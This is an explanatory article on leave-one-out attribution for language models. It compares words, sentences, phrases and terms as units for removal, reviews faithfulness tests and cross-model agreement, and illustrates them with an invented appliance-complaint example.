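# Leave-one-out attribution for language models: choosing between words and sentences, and what the alternatives cost

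## Removing one part of an input to see what it contributed

Leave-one-out attribution (LOO) explains a single output of a language model by scoring each part of the input. An analyst removes one part, runs the model again on the rest, and records how much the output changes. The analyst then puts that part back and repeats the process with the next one until every part has a score. The parts can be words, sentences or paragraphs. Much of the skill is in choosing which to use, because the size of the parts determines how many runs are needed and what each score describes.

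Leave-one-out attribution can be done without access to the model's internals. However, it uses the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a chat window doesn't normally show.

### What a language model returns

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it and runs the model again to get new probabilities. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. English tokens are mostly whole words. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin find 27 in a 12-word German title.

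The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens. For "all the", that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. In lecture slides on a much simpler model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words, Jurafsky gets 0.000031 for the sentence "I want english food". An answer of several hundred tokens can have a probability too small for a computer to store.

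The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, because they turn the product into a sum. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the log-probability of a sequence as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For "all the", in natural logarithms, that is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. Log-probabilities are useful for attribution because the difference between two of them corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A fall of 0.69 means the probability halved, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

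### The leave-one-out score

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe feature attribution as giving each word, phrase or span of an input a score for its relevance to one prediction. The result is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns this output for this input and makes no claim about the model's behaviour in general. They call leave-one-out the most straightforward strategy in the family of methods that alter the input. For language models, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it like this, with "unit" standing here for whatever piece of text comes out in one step:

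score of unit *i* = log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without unit *i*)

The model generates the answer once, from the full input. Each later run leaves out one unit and measures how probable that same answer would have been, usually as a log-probability, though other measurements are possible. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a closely related measure as the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the whole prompt and its probability once the information from one token is removed.

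Leave-one-out attribution runs the model *n* + 1 times for an input of *n* units, once on the full input and once with each unit removed. Ten sentences need only 11 runs, but ten thousand tokens need 10,001. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) regard the exact calculation as probably intractable when *n* is large.

Take an invented case. A shop that sells household appliances uses a language model to sort complaints. The prompt, meaning the shop's standing instructions to the model, has 8 sentences (160 words) on how to decide whether a complaint is urgent. The document is a complaint from a customer whose new electric heater gives off smoke. It has 7 sentences and 150 words, among them 70 distinct content terms: meaningful words and fixed phrases, such as "smoke" or "extension lead", which count once however often they occur. The model's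 answer is "urgent", with a probability of 0.80. Here are three removals, with made-up numbers:

| Unit removed | Probability of "urgent" | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full input) | 0.80 | −0.223 | |
| The term "smoke", everywhere in the complaint | 0.50 | −0.693 | +0.470 |
| The prompt sentence "A complaint is less urgent if the customer has stopped using the product." | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.118 |
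| The term "receipt" | 0.79 | −0.236 | +0.013 |

The positive score means that "smoke" supported the answer, because removing it makes "urgent" much less likely. The negative score belongs to a unit that made "urgent" less likely. The customer had unplugged the heater, so the rule about products no longer in use counted against urgency, but the model still answered "urgent". Removing "receipt" made almost no difference. A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a unit is irrelevant, because a unit can also score zero when another unit is enough to produce the same answer.

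Smaller units require many more runs, even in this short example. Scoring all 15 sentences takes 16 runs. Scoring the prompt by sentence and the complaint by term takes 79 (8 sentences, 70 terms and the full input), and scoring all 310 words one by one takes 311.

Not all researchers keep the sign of the score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) starts from the same formula, sets every negative score to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) take the absolute value when they score prompt words against a whole response, arguing that a change in either direction shows dependence. Both methods are reasonable for their purposes, but here the first would make the rule about products no longer in use seem as irrelevant as the receipt, and the second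 would make it seem to support the answer when it counted against it.

### From grey squares to whole documents

The idea came to language from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a technique called occlusion. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore strongly activate a feature inside the network without having the most effect on the output, and occlusion measures only the effect on the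 output.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the same with words in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They took networks trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, erased one word at a time, and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The highest-ranked words for their best network were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful", all plausible signs of a reviewer's opinion.

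The negative scores were more useful than the positive ones because they identified words that had pushed the network toward the wrong label. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and "skip" scored −0.83 in one that urged readers to skip work and see the film. Li and colleagues grouped such cases into patterns, including sentiment words that only describe the plot and sentiment words inside a concession.

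A negative score means something different in their results than in more recent ones. They measured the change in the *correct* label, so a negative score marked a word that caused errors. When the target is the model's own answer, as in the formula above, a negative score marks a word that counted against that answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

Work on generative models has used larger units. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) adapted Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods that include one-at-a-time removal, to these models. Users can choose tokens, words, phrases or full sentences as the units. Miglani, Yang and colleagues also warned that scores from separate removals may miss interactions between units. Liu and colleagues scored the sentences and paragraphs in passages that a system gives a model along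 with a question. This kind of work is called "context attribution".

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) extends the method to AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. It removes one earlier component of an agent's record at a time and measures the change in a later action's average log-likelihood per token. Averaging keeps actions from getting large scores just because they are long. As of November 2026, exact LOO values are still the target that Liaw and colleagues aim to estimate with fewer runs.

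### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Most people who see words highlighted by importance will check whether the highlights look sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to humans, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. Because a list of attribution scores contains no reasoning steps, it can be faithful only in the narrower sense of reflecting what the output depends on.

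Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the type of highlight would indicate whether the answer was correct, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since someone who could tell by looking which words the model relied on would not need the explanation.

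The opposite case, an attribution that is faithful but implausible, is easy to find when the units are single words. Jiang and colleagues give an example from a model partway through a chain of reasoning. With the text intact, the most likely next word is "complete", at 14.4%. Removing one earlier "and" lowers "complete" to 8.5% and leaves "significant" at 12.1%, so "significant" becomes the prediction. By the formula above, "and" scores about 0.53, higher than "smoke" in the invented complaint. When asked, the same model predicted that removing "and" would change nothing.

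The researchers collected 150 words that the model judged irrelevant but whose removal had flipped a prediction. Annotators rated 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step, so human readers would probably have agreed with the model. The dependence is still real, because removing the words changed the predictions, but it may not deserve attention. For example, a switch from "complete" to "significant" may alter the wording of a sentence without changing the final answer.

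Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation, so it will always fail on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

### Tests of a ranking

The common tests of faithfulness replace the human judge with further removals. They take the units in order of their scores and check whether the output behaves as the ranking implies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, define two such tests, using plain probabilities instead of logarithms:

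comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the top-ranked units)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | top-ranked units alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the answer loses support when the top-ranked units are removed. The name "sufficiency" misleads people, because a *low* value is good. It means that the top-ranked units alone preserve the answer.

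Suppose that removing the five top-ranked terms from the complaint lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.15, while keeping only those terms and the prompt gives 0.74. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 (0.80 − 0.15) and sufficiency is 0.06 (0.80 − 0.74), both good results. The second test has to keep the prompt because it contains the task instructions.

Five is an arbitrary cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Their results for film reviews show that the ranking that better matches human judgment can be less faithful to the model. They compared rankings from attention, the weights with which a network combines its tokens, with rankings from LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered inputs. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure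 of overlap), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for a random ranking).

Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea to every possible cut-off. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed testing heat maps of images by disturbing regions of the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed this approach into two curves in *RISE*. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with the most important. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a small area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a large area under it is better. With text, words or sentences take the place of pixels.

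All of these tests depend on how the model behaves when most of an input is missing, and that behaviour can be odd. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict "balloon", whatever the patch contains. Five isolated words from a complaint are also an unusual input for a language model.

The tests are also somewhat biased towards LOO. The unit with the highest LOO score is, by definition, the one whose removal lowers the probability of the answer most, so no other ranking can beat LOO on comprehensiveness when the test removes a single unit in the same way. Some researchers use LOO itself as the standard. Liu and colleagues, for example, rate a faster method by how well it recovers the units with unusually large LOO scores. This is a fair test of how well a method approximates LOO, but it cannot reveal errors in LOO. Comprehensiveness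 can reveal them when the test removes two or more units together, because LOO only measures the effect of removing each unit alone.

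## Choosing the size of the parts: words, sentences or paragraphs

Leave-one-out attribution has no natural unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists "What is the feature?" among the open difficulties for language models, and the candidates range from pieces of words to whole documents. The choice affects both the amount of computation and the kind of input the model receives, because removing a word changes a text in a different way than removing a sentence.

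The heater complaint shows the difference. Suppose one of its seven sentences is "I unplugged it at once", and the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "unplugged" into "un" and "plugged". With made-up counts of tokens, phrases and paragraphs, the options look like this:

| Unit | Units in the complaint | Model runs | Piece removed | What remains of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
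| Token | 190 | 191 | "un" | "I plugged it at once" |
| Word | 150 | 151 | "unplugged" | "I it at once" |
| Phrase | 45 | 46 | "unplugged it" | "I at once" |
| Sentence | 7 | 8 | "I unplugged it at once" | Nothing |
| Paragraph | 2 | 3 | The sentence and three others | Nothing |

The token is the worst unit here, because removing "un" from "unplugged" makes it appear that the customer plugged the heater in. Removing the whole word leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Removing the sentence leaves a complaint that a customer could have written, while removing the whole paragraph doesn't show which of its four sentences mattered.

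### What changes as the units grow

In ordinary prose, scoring sentences instead of words typically cuts the number of runs steeply. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences in passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The runs needed to score every word in one such passage are enough to score every sentence in more than 20.

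Most single words also have little effect on the answer, so many word scores are near zero and their order may be due to chance. This matters most with hosted models, which run on a company's servers and can return slightly different probabilities for the same input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) repeated a set of sentence removals with GPT-4o. The scores from two runs had a correlation of .953, but the rankings had a correlation of only .869 because the order of the near-zero scores changed. In the invented complaint, this kind of variation could easily exceed the +0.013 for "receipt", but not the +0.470 for "smoke".

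Larger units usually have larger effects, but not when their parts affect the output in opposite ways. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it", which a Llama 2 model classified as positive. If this were one sentence of a longer review, removing it would remove both the praise and the dislike, and the sentence might score close to zero even though both halves affected the answer. Splitting the sentence at "but" would avoid this by giving each half its own score.

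Removal also damages grammar. Rychener and colleagues removed either one random sentence or as many random words as that sentence contained from each of 10,000 passages. They then used the language model BERT to turn each version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. Removing scattered words shifted the vectors about twice as far from the originals as removing a sentence did (8.6 against 4.1, on a measure of the distance between two distributions). In a second test, a classifier could distinguish passages missing five words from intact ones, but for most of the language models it did little better than chance when a sentence was missing.

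These results count more against methods that remove many words at once than against LOO, which removes one word and leaves the other 149 in place. Removing one word can still give a misleading score. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if the text has no verb. Removing "was" from "The food was nice" would flip its prediction, so "was" would get a high score for a reason that never arises in real reviews. Removing a sentence also does some damage, because without the sentence that introduces the heater, the "it" in the next one refers to nothing.

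Smaller units locate influential text more precisely but give less context. In a film review that Rychener and colleagues analysed, word scores and sentence scores both pick out "worst", but only the sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain and not the worst screenplay.

A sentence is sometimes too large a unit. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose tool *CafGa* lets users define their own units, describe a case in which GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences, but the user couldn't tell whether the model had relied on tartare being the *only* dish. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases received high scores, and a fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96. That measure uses deletion and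 insertion curves plotted against the share of words removed, so a split that isolates a few decisive words tends to score higher. This is also a single case, and the scores were estimated Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of removals.

### Why word scores don't add up

Some meanings come from a group of words rather than any single word. Boyle and colleagues use a sentence about a long and arduous journey in which "the incredible view at the top made it worth it". The last four words together express the verdict. Negation causes a different problem, as in "The heater is not safe", which could be added to the complaint. The table below uses made-up probabilities. On the full input, the answer is "positive" for the journey (0.90) and "urgent" for the heater (0.80).

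| Text | Removed | Probability of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | "made" | 0.88 | +0.022 |
| Journey | The first "it" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Journey | "worth" | 0.80 | +0.118 |
| Journey | The second "it" | 0.89 | +0.011 |
| Journey | "made it worth it" | 0.60 | +0.405 |
| Heater | "not" | 0.45 | +0.575 |
| Heater | "safe" | 0.74 | +0.078 |
| Heater | "heater" | 0.79 | +0.013 |
| Heater | "The" or "is" | 0.80 | 0 |
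| Heater | The whole sentence | 0.72 | +0.105 |

The four words of the idiom score 0.151 in total, but removing the whole phrase gives 0.405. Each word is easy to guess from the other three, so removing one alone changes little. In the sentence with the negation, the word scores add up to too much. They total 0.666, more than six times the score for removing the whole sentence, because removing "not" turns a warning into an assurance that the heater is safe. The score of +0.575 for "not" correctly measures that reversal, but it would be misleading as a measure of the warning's contribution.

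*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) found a related failure in existing methods, which gave nearly the same scores to positive and negative phrases in Yelp reviews when those phrases sat inside a longer phrase of the opposite sentiment. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) then required scores to be non-additive, meaning that a phrase's importance should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. The difference between the two is the surplus from combining the words, which in the table is +0.254 for "made it worth it" and −0.561 for the sentence about the heater.

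Adding up scores is still common. PromptExp masks one token at a time and sums the token scores to score words, sentences or whole components of a prompt. In the version that performed best overall in its tests, a token's score is one minus the similarity in meaning between the new output and the original. These scores are never negative, so opposing effects can't cancel, and long sentences score higher just because they have more tokens. A sentence of thirty tokens scoring 0.02 each totals 0.60, which outranks a short sentence whose one decisive token scores 0.50. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores instead, which removes the advantage of length but makes a decisive word count for less in a long sentence.

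Summing token scores into a sentence score is easier to defend when the token scores add up to the model's output by design, as they do in SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. But *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) found that sentence scores summed from tokens often varied more from run to run than the token scores themselves. Scores computed by removing whole sentences varied less than token scores in every combination of model and dataset.

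Rychener and colleagues compared the two approaches on passages in which one known sentence answers a question. With ten altered texts per passage, a method that removed whole sentences scored 88.6 out of 100 for picking out the right sentence, while summed word scores from LIME reached 37.7. With 100 altered texts, LIME reached 58.0. The gap is partly due to using only ten altered texts, which is very few for a passage of 138 words, but needing fewer altered texts is one reason to choose larger units.

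An analyst who wants LOO scores for sentences has little reason to sum word scores, because removing each whole sentence also takes fewer model runs.

### Do two models agree on which words matter?

Chlenski and colleagues, a group at Meta, compared the two sizes while studying whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. They computed LOO scores on the same texts for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Each input consisted of a fixed instruction, a passage and a true-or-false question from the BoolQ dataset. The target was the log-odds of the answer:

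log-odds = log p("true") − log p("false")

They removed each sentence in turn from 3,270 inputs, including the instruction and the question, which made 27,516 removals per model. Scoring every word would have taken 476,154 removals, so they drew a random sample of 10,000. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they then computed r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other model's scores. It ranges from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation).

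The median r² between models was .451 for sentences and .168 for words. It was about .72 for the log-odds on intact inputs, so models that gave largely similar answers still differed in which words those answers depended on.

Random variation in the measurements can't explain the drop, because the median fell just as sharply, from .399 to .165, among the five models that ran on the researchers' own hardware and gave identical results every time. Removing the whole question moves every model away from the answer it gave, which could inflate the sentence figure, but the median was still .404 on passage sentences alone.

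So word scores seem more specific to a model than sentence scores, and the results by family are consistent with this. For words, the median was .258 for two models of the same family and .161 for models of different families. For sentences, the medians were closer, at .489 and .439.

An attribution score should describe one model, and two models may well rely on different words to reach the same answer, so scores that differ between models aren't necessarily wrong. But a score can also be perfectly repeatable and still reflect an arbitrary reaction to a sentence broken by the deletion. Comparing models can't show which of these explains the difference.

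Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Two such classifiers have no obvious reason to rely on different words. The experiment ranked tokens and sentences by their SHAP scores and compared the top quarter of each classifier's ranking. For all four models tested, sentence rankings agreed better than token rankings on film reviews and medical abstracts, but worse on Wikipedia articles. These results are only indirect evidence about LOO on current models, because they use SHAP and small models of BERT's generation.

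Sentence scores are therefore probably steadier, but not for every kind of text. It is safest to treat a LOO word score as a fact about one model and one exact wording. A quick check is to reword the sentence slightly, remove the word again and compare the scores. Anyone who has to use a proxy model (a smaller or open model in place of the one they want to explain) has a stronger reason to prefer sentences, because one model's word scores are poor predictors of another's.

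### How software splits a text

The tutorial for the Captum library shows how to define custom units, using the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Splitting it into tokens can cut "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and even the whole word means little without "Coast". Instead, the user writes a template with slots for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and only the contents of the slots count as units. The user can also group slots, so that "Palm Coast" and "FL" form one unit, and "Dave" and "His" another. Miglani and colleagues recommend grouping parts of a text that are highly correlated.

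*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with a single setting for scoring tokens, words or sentences. Words are the default because word pieces and special tokens are hard to interpret. However, a code comment in Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* lists all tokens as the default, so it is safer to choose the size explicitly. The setting's effect also depends on the method. According to Interpreto's *API* page, gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token, always score tokens first and then combine the scores by sum, mean, maximum or another rule. Their sentence scores therefore have the problems of adding up scores described above.

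Other tools set the size automatically. By default, Aleph Alpha's explanation tool uses whichever size gives a number of scores closest to 30. This is usually sentences for a long document, and may be words or tokens for a short prompt.

The best size depends on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested words and sentences on 20 conversations with AI agents. Sentences worked better for scores based on a model's attention weights, which tend to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens. Words worked better for another method, AttnTrace, but made it too slow to use at scale.

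Automatic sentence splitters rely heavily on punctuation, so they work well on plain prose but often badly on other material. A simple one will cut "The heater (model no. 4) gives off smoke" after "no." If the shop's prompt lists hazards on separate lines without full stops, the whole list may become one unit. The attribution-graph method avoids this by splitting at line breaks before running a standard sentence tokenizer. But then the opening line, "Treat a complaint as urgent if it mentions:", becomes a separate unit. Removing it leaves a list of hazards with no instruction attached, so its score measures the effect of the list as a whole. Line breaks are also unreliable in text copied from a PDF, where they may fall in the middle of every sentence.

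Tables and code need their own units. A table row makes sense only with its header, so the header should stay while the rows are removed one at a time. Removing a single line of code can cause a syntax error, and the score then mostly measures the model's response to broken code, so a complete statement or function is a better unit.

On average, exact boundaries may not matter much. In a side experiment, Chlenski and colleagues used a cruder splitter that produced fewer units per passage, and agreement between open models was again about .40. But one bad cut can still spoil a single explanation. Printing the list of units and reading it before running any models is a quick way to catch bad cuts.

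### A procedure for choosing a size

1. Start from the decision that depends on the result. To find out which rule in a prompt needs rewriting, use sentences, since each usually states one rule. To find out which detail of a document triggered an answer, use words or phrases. To find out which part of a long file the model relied on, use paragraphs.
2. Count the units at that size, add one for the full input, and multiply by the number of outputs that need explaining. If the total exceeds the budget, move up a size. Rychener and colleagues suggest words for texts as short as tweets, and paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend strongly on one another.
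3. Split the text with software and repair the result by hand. Keep names and idioms whole, and keep "not" together with whatever it negates. Cut a sentence in two if its halves point to different answers.
4. With a hosted model, run the full input several times and see how much the target varies. Treat any score within that range as zero. If nearly all the scores are that small, use larger units.
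5. If a high-scoring sentence is still too vague, split that sentence into phrases and score those. Do the same for any low-scoring sentence that contains a "but", because two strong effects may have cancelled out.

If the shop needs finer detail on two sentences of the complaint, it can split each into six phrases. This adds only 12 runs to the 16 needed for sentences and avoids scoring every word.

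## Splitting a document into terms and a prompt into sentences

Most inputs to a language model have parts that serve different purposes. The shop's prompt explains how to judge a complaint, and the complaint is the document to be judged. An analyst can use a mixed split, removing terms from the document and whole sentences from the prompt.

The case for doing this has three premises:

1. A document supplies evidence, and single terms often carry that evidence.
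2. A prompt supplies instructions. An instruction is usually a whole sentence, which stops making sense or means something else when a word is missing.
3. The user can rewrite a sentence of the prompt but can usually only inspect the document.

The mixed split also needs far fewer runs than scoring every word. For the heater complaint, it takes 79 runs instead of 311. Replacing the prompt's 160 words with 8 sentences saves 152 runs, and replacing the complaint's 150 words with 70 terms saves the other 80.

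Using sentences throughout would take even fewer runs (16), so the number of runs can't justify using terms. It may also become a weaker reason for using sentences, because Liaw and colleagues have a method for estimating leave-one-out scores in which the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the input, as long as the model meets a stability assumption. The mixed split therefore needs support from the premises themselves.

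### Terms as evidence in a document

People explained a document's label by its terms long before today's language models. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) classified web pages as adult or non-adult, using 25,706 pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. The data came from a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable pages. They define an explanation as a set of words whose joint removal changes the label, where putting any of them back restores the original label.

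Their search for such a set starts with leave-one-out, which removes each word alone and records how far the classifier's score moves. If no single removal changes the label, the search pairs the word that moved the score most with every other word in the document. It then keeps extending whichever combination has moved the score furthest. In the heater complaint, removing "smoke" lowers the probability of "urgent" to 0.50, which doesn't clearly change the answer, so the search would go on to pairs that contain "smoke".

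The explanations were often about a dozen words long, and people could mostly understand them at a glance. The odd ones made sense on reflection. For example, one included "welcome" because adult sites often open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age. A general list of the classifier's most heavily weighted words was far less useful. Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 of those words to explain even half of the pages, because different pages got the same label for different reasons.

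Martens and Provost's results are good evidence that people can make sense of terms, but much weaker evidence that terms can be removed cleanly from a language model's input. The classifiers they studied used weighted word counts and ignored word order, so removing a word set one number to zero and still left a normal input. Removing "smoke" from "The heater gives off smoke" leaves a language model with a broken sentence.

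A study in forensic linguistics comes closer to that situation. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) trained classifiers to guess which German-speaking region a social media post came from, and scored words by leave-one-out. They focused on a German version of BERT, which takes word order into account. The highest-scoring words included "Matura", the Austrian name for a school-leaving diploma, and "Isch", a Swiss German spelling of "is". About 14% of the top words were place names or related words, such as "Zürich". This matters to an investigator because someone who mentions Zürich may not write like a person from there.

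The posts averaged only 11.5 tokens, so removing a sentence would often have removed the whole post, making sentence scores almost useless here. But the published word lists look tidier than a typical single explanation, because Roemling and colleagues used only posts that the classifier got right and discarded any word that came up for more than one region or in only one post.

Terms are also the usual unit for explaining search results. In *ir_explain*, a library of explanation methods for search, an explanation of one document's rank is typically a list of terms with positive or negative weights (Saha, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

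*CREDENCE*, by Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023), is an exception and the clearest precedent against the mixed split, because it reverses the units, using sentences for documents and terms for search queries. It looks for the smallest set of sentences whose removal pushes a document out of the top results, and it removes whole sentences to avoid corrupting the document's grammar. For queries, it adds one or more terms at a time to see whether the document rises in the results.

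Its main example is a fake news article that ranked third for the query "covid outbreak". Removing the first and last sentences dropped the article out of the top ten, to eleventh. The tool tries sentences with more query terms first, and both of these contained "covid" and "outbreak". In another part of the demonstration, a user kept the sentences but replaced "covid" and "covid-19" with "flu" throughout and edited out "outbreak". The article again fell to eleventh.

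Both edits show what the rank depended on, but the edit to the terms is more precise, since it shows that the sentences mattered because of two words in them. That edit also kept the grammar intact, because the user replaced the words rather than deleting them. However, a search engine is close to the most favourable case for terms, because matching the words of a query is a large part of how it ranks documents.

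Terms work less well for answering questions from a passage. Chlenski and colleagues note that when the answer to a BoolQ question is "true", one sentence of the passage usually states it. A reader checking the answer needs that sentence rather than a list of its nouns. The same is probably true when a model has to say who pays for repairs under a lease. "Tenant", "landlord" and "repairs" may all get high scores, but a reader can't work out from those words alone who pays.

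The first premise therefore holds best when the model has to recognise something, such as a hazard, a topic or a dialect, and worst when the model has to find a statement and report its content.

Another problem is that word scores differ so much between models. Chlenski and colleagues found this by deleting single occurrences of words, including function words like "the". Terms exclude function words, and deleting a term removes every occurrence of it. Scores for terms might therefore vary less between models, but we can't tell from their experiment.

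### Removing every occurrence of a term

Suppose the complaint contains the word "smoke" twice. With made-up numbers, removing only the first "smoke" lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.77, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.78. The scores are +0.038 and +0.025, so neither occurrence looks important. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.50, for a score of +0.470. Removing one occurrence leaves the other in the complaint, so only the joint removal shows how much the answer depends on the mention of smoke.

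Roemling and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier study of dialects, which removed one position at a time and kept the largest score for any word that occurred more than once. In the example, this would give "smoke" +0.038, less than a tenth of its joint score. Roemling and colleagues instead remove all occurrences of each distinct word in a post together. Martens and Provost do the same, which is the natural choice for a classifier that works with word counts, because each word is a single variable.

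With a language model, the analyst has some decisions to make before running anything:

- Word forms. "Smoke", "smoking" and "smoky" probably belong together, because leaving one of them in would protect the answer just as a second "smoke" does. A program that only matches exact strings will miss this.
- Words with two meanings. "Lead" in "extension lead" has nothing to do with "lead" in "this could lead to a fire". Treating "extension lead" as a fixed phrase keeps them apart.
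- The prompt. If one of the shop's rules also mentions smoke, a search-and-delete over the whole input will damage the rule along with the evidence. The deletion should apply only to the document.
- Very frequent terms. If "heater" occurs nine times, removing it leaves nine gaps, and the score partly reflects the state of the text. Replacing the word with a neutral one such as "product" does less damage.

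Removing terms can't show that a label depends on a term's absence. If the model labels a complaint "routine" because the complaint mentions no hazard, there is no hazard term to remove. Martens and Provost treat this as a separate problem. They explain why a document got a label of interest, such as "adult", but not why it was assigned the default class, which often means only that the document contained none of the many possible signs of the label of interest.

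In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) look for words to add to a document that ranks too low. Their additions improved the document's rank in 46% to 82% of cases, depending on the search model, the dataset and the settings. Adding the query words missing from the document worked in 34% to 63%. An analyst can similarly add "smoke" to a routine complaint and run the model again, but the result measures the effect of adding a word, so it isn't a leave-one-out score.

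### Sentences as instructions in a prompt

One of the shop's rules is "A complaint is less urgent if the customer has stopped using the product." Deleting "less" gives "A complaint is urgent if the customer has stopped using the product," which is grammatical but reverses the rule. The customer unplugged the heater, so the probability of "urgent" might rise to 0.93, compared with 0.90 when the whole rule is deleted. The word would then score −0.151 and the whole rule −0.118.

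Other deletions do less harm. Without "A" at the start, the rule means the same thing, and a language model would have no trouble with it. But the analyst can't tell in advance whether deleting a word will preserve the rule's meaning, break the rule or turn it into a different one. Removing the whole sentence is easier to interpret, because it leaves a prompt that the shop could have written.

Search queries have a similar problem. In *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance*, Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2022) tried to find which words of a document correspond to which words of a query. They first tried deleting the rest of the query. But deleting "SIGIR 2022" from "Where is SIGIR 2022" leaves "Where is", which is a different request, and their search model searched for pages about how people use that expression. They then replaced the deleted part, for example with the name of another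 conference, and added the same name to the document.

They then checked how often a necessity test distinguished a sensible query-document match from a random one. The test gave different results for the two in only 13% of cases with deletion, compared with 68% with replacement. This test used a yes-or-no judgement of relevance. A version based on probabilities showed almost no difference between deletion and replacement, so the size of the gap should be treated with caution.

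*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to treat each sentence of the input prompt as one feature, which gives about 15 to 24 features per prompt.

Keeping the number of prompt units small also matters because the shop uses the same prompt for every complaint. A rule about refunds will score close to zero on the heater complaint but may be essential for others, so the shop shouldn't delete a rule because of its score on one complaint. To judge the rules properly, it could score them on 50 complaints and look at the results together. That takes 450 runs with sentences (9 for each complaint) and 8,050 with words.

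### Do single words matter in prompts?

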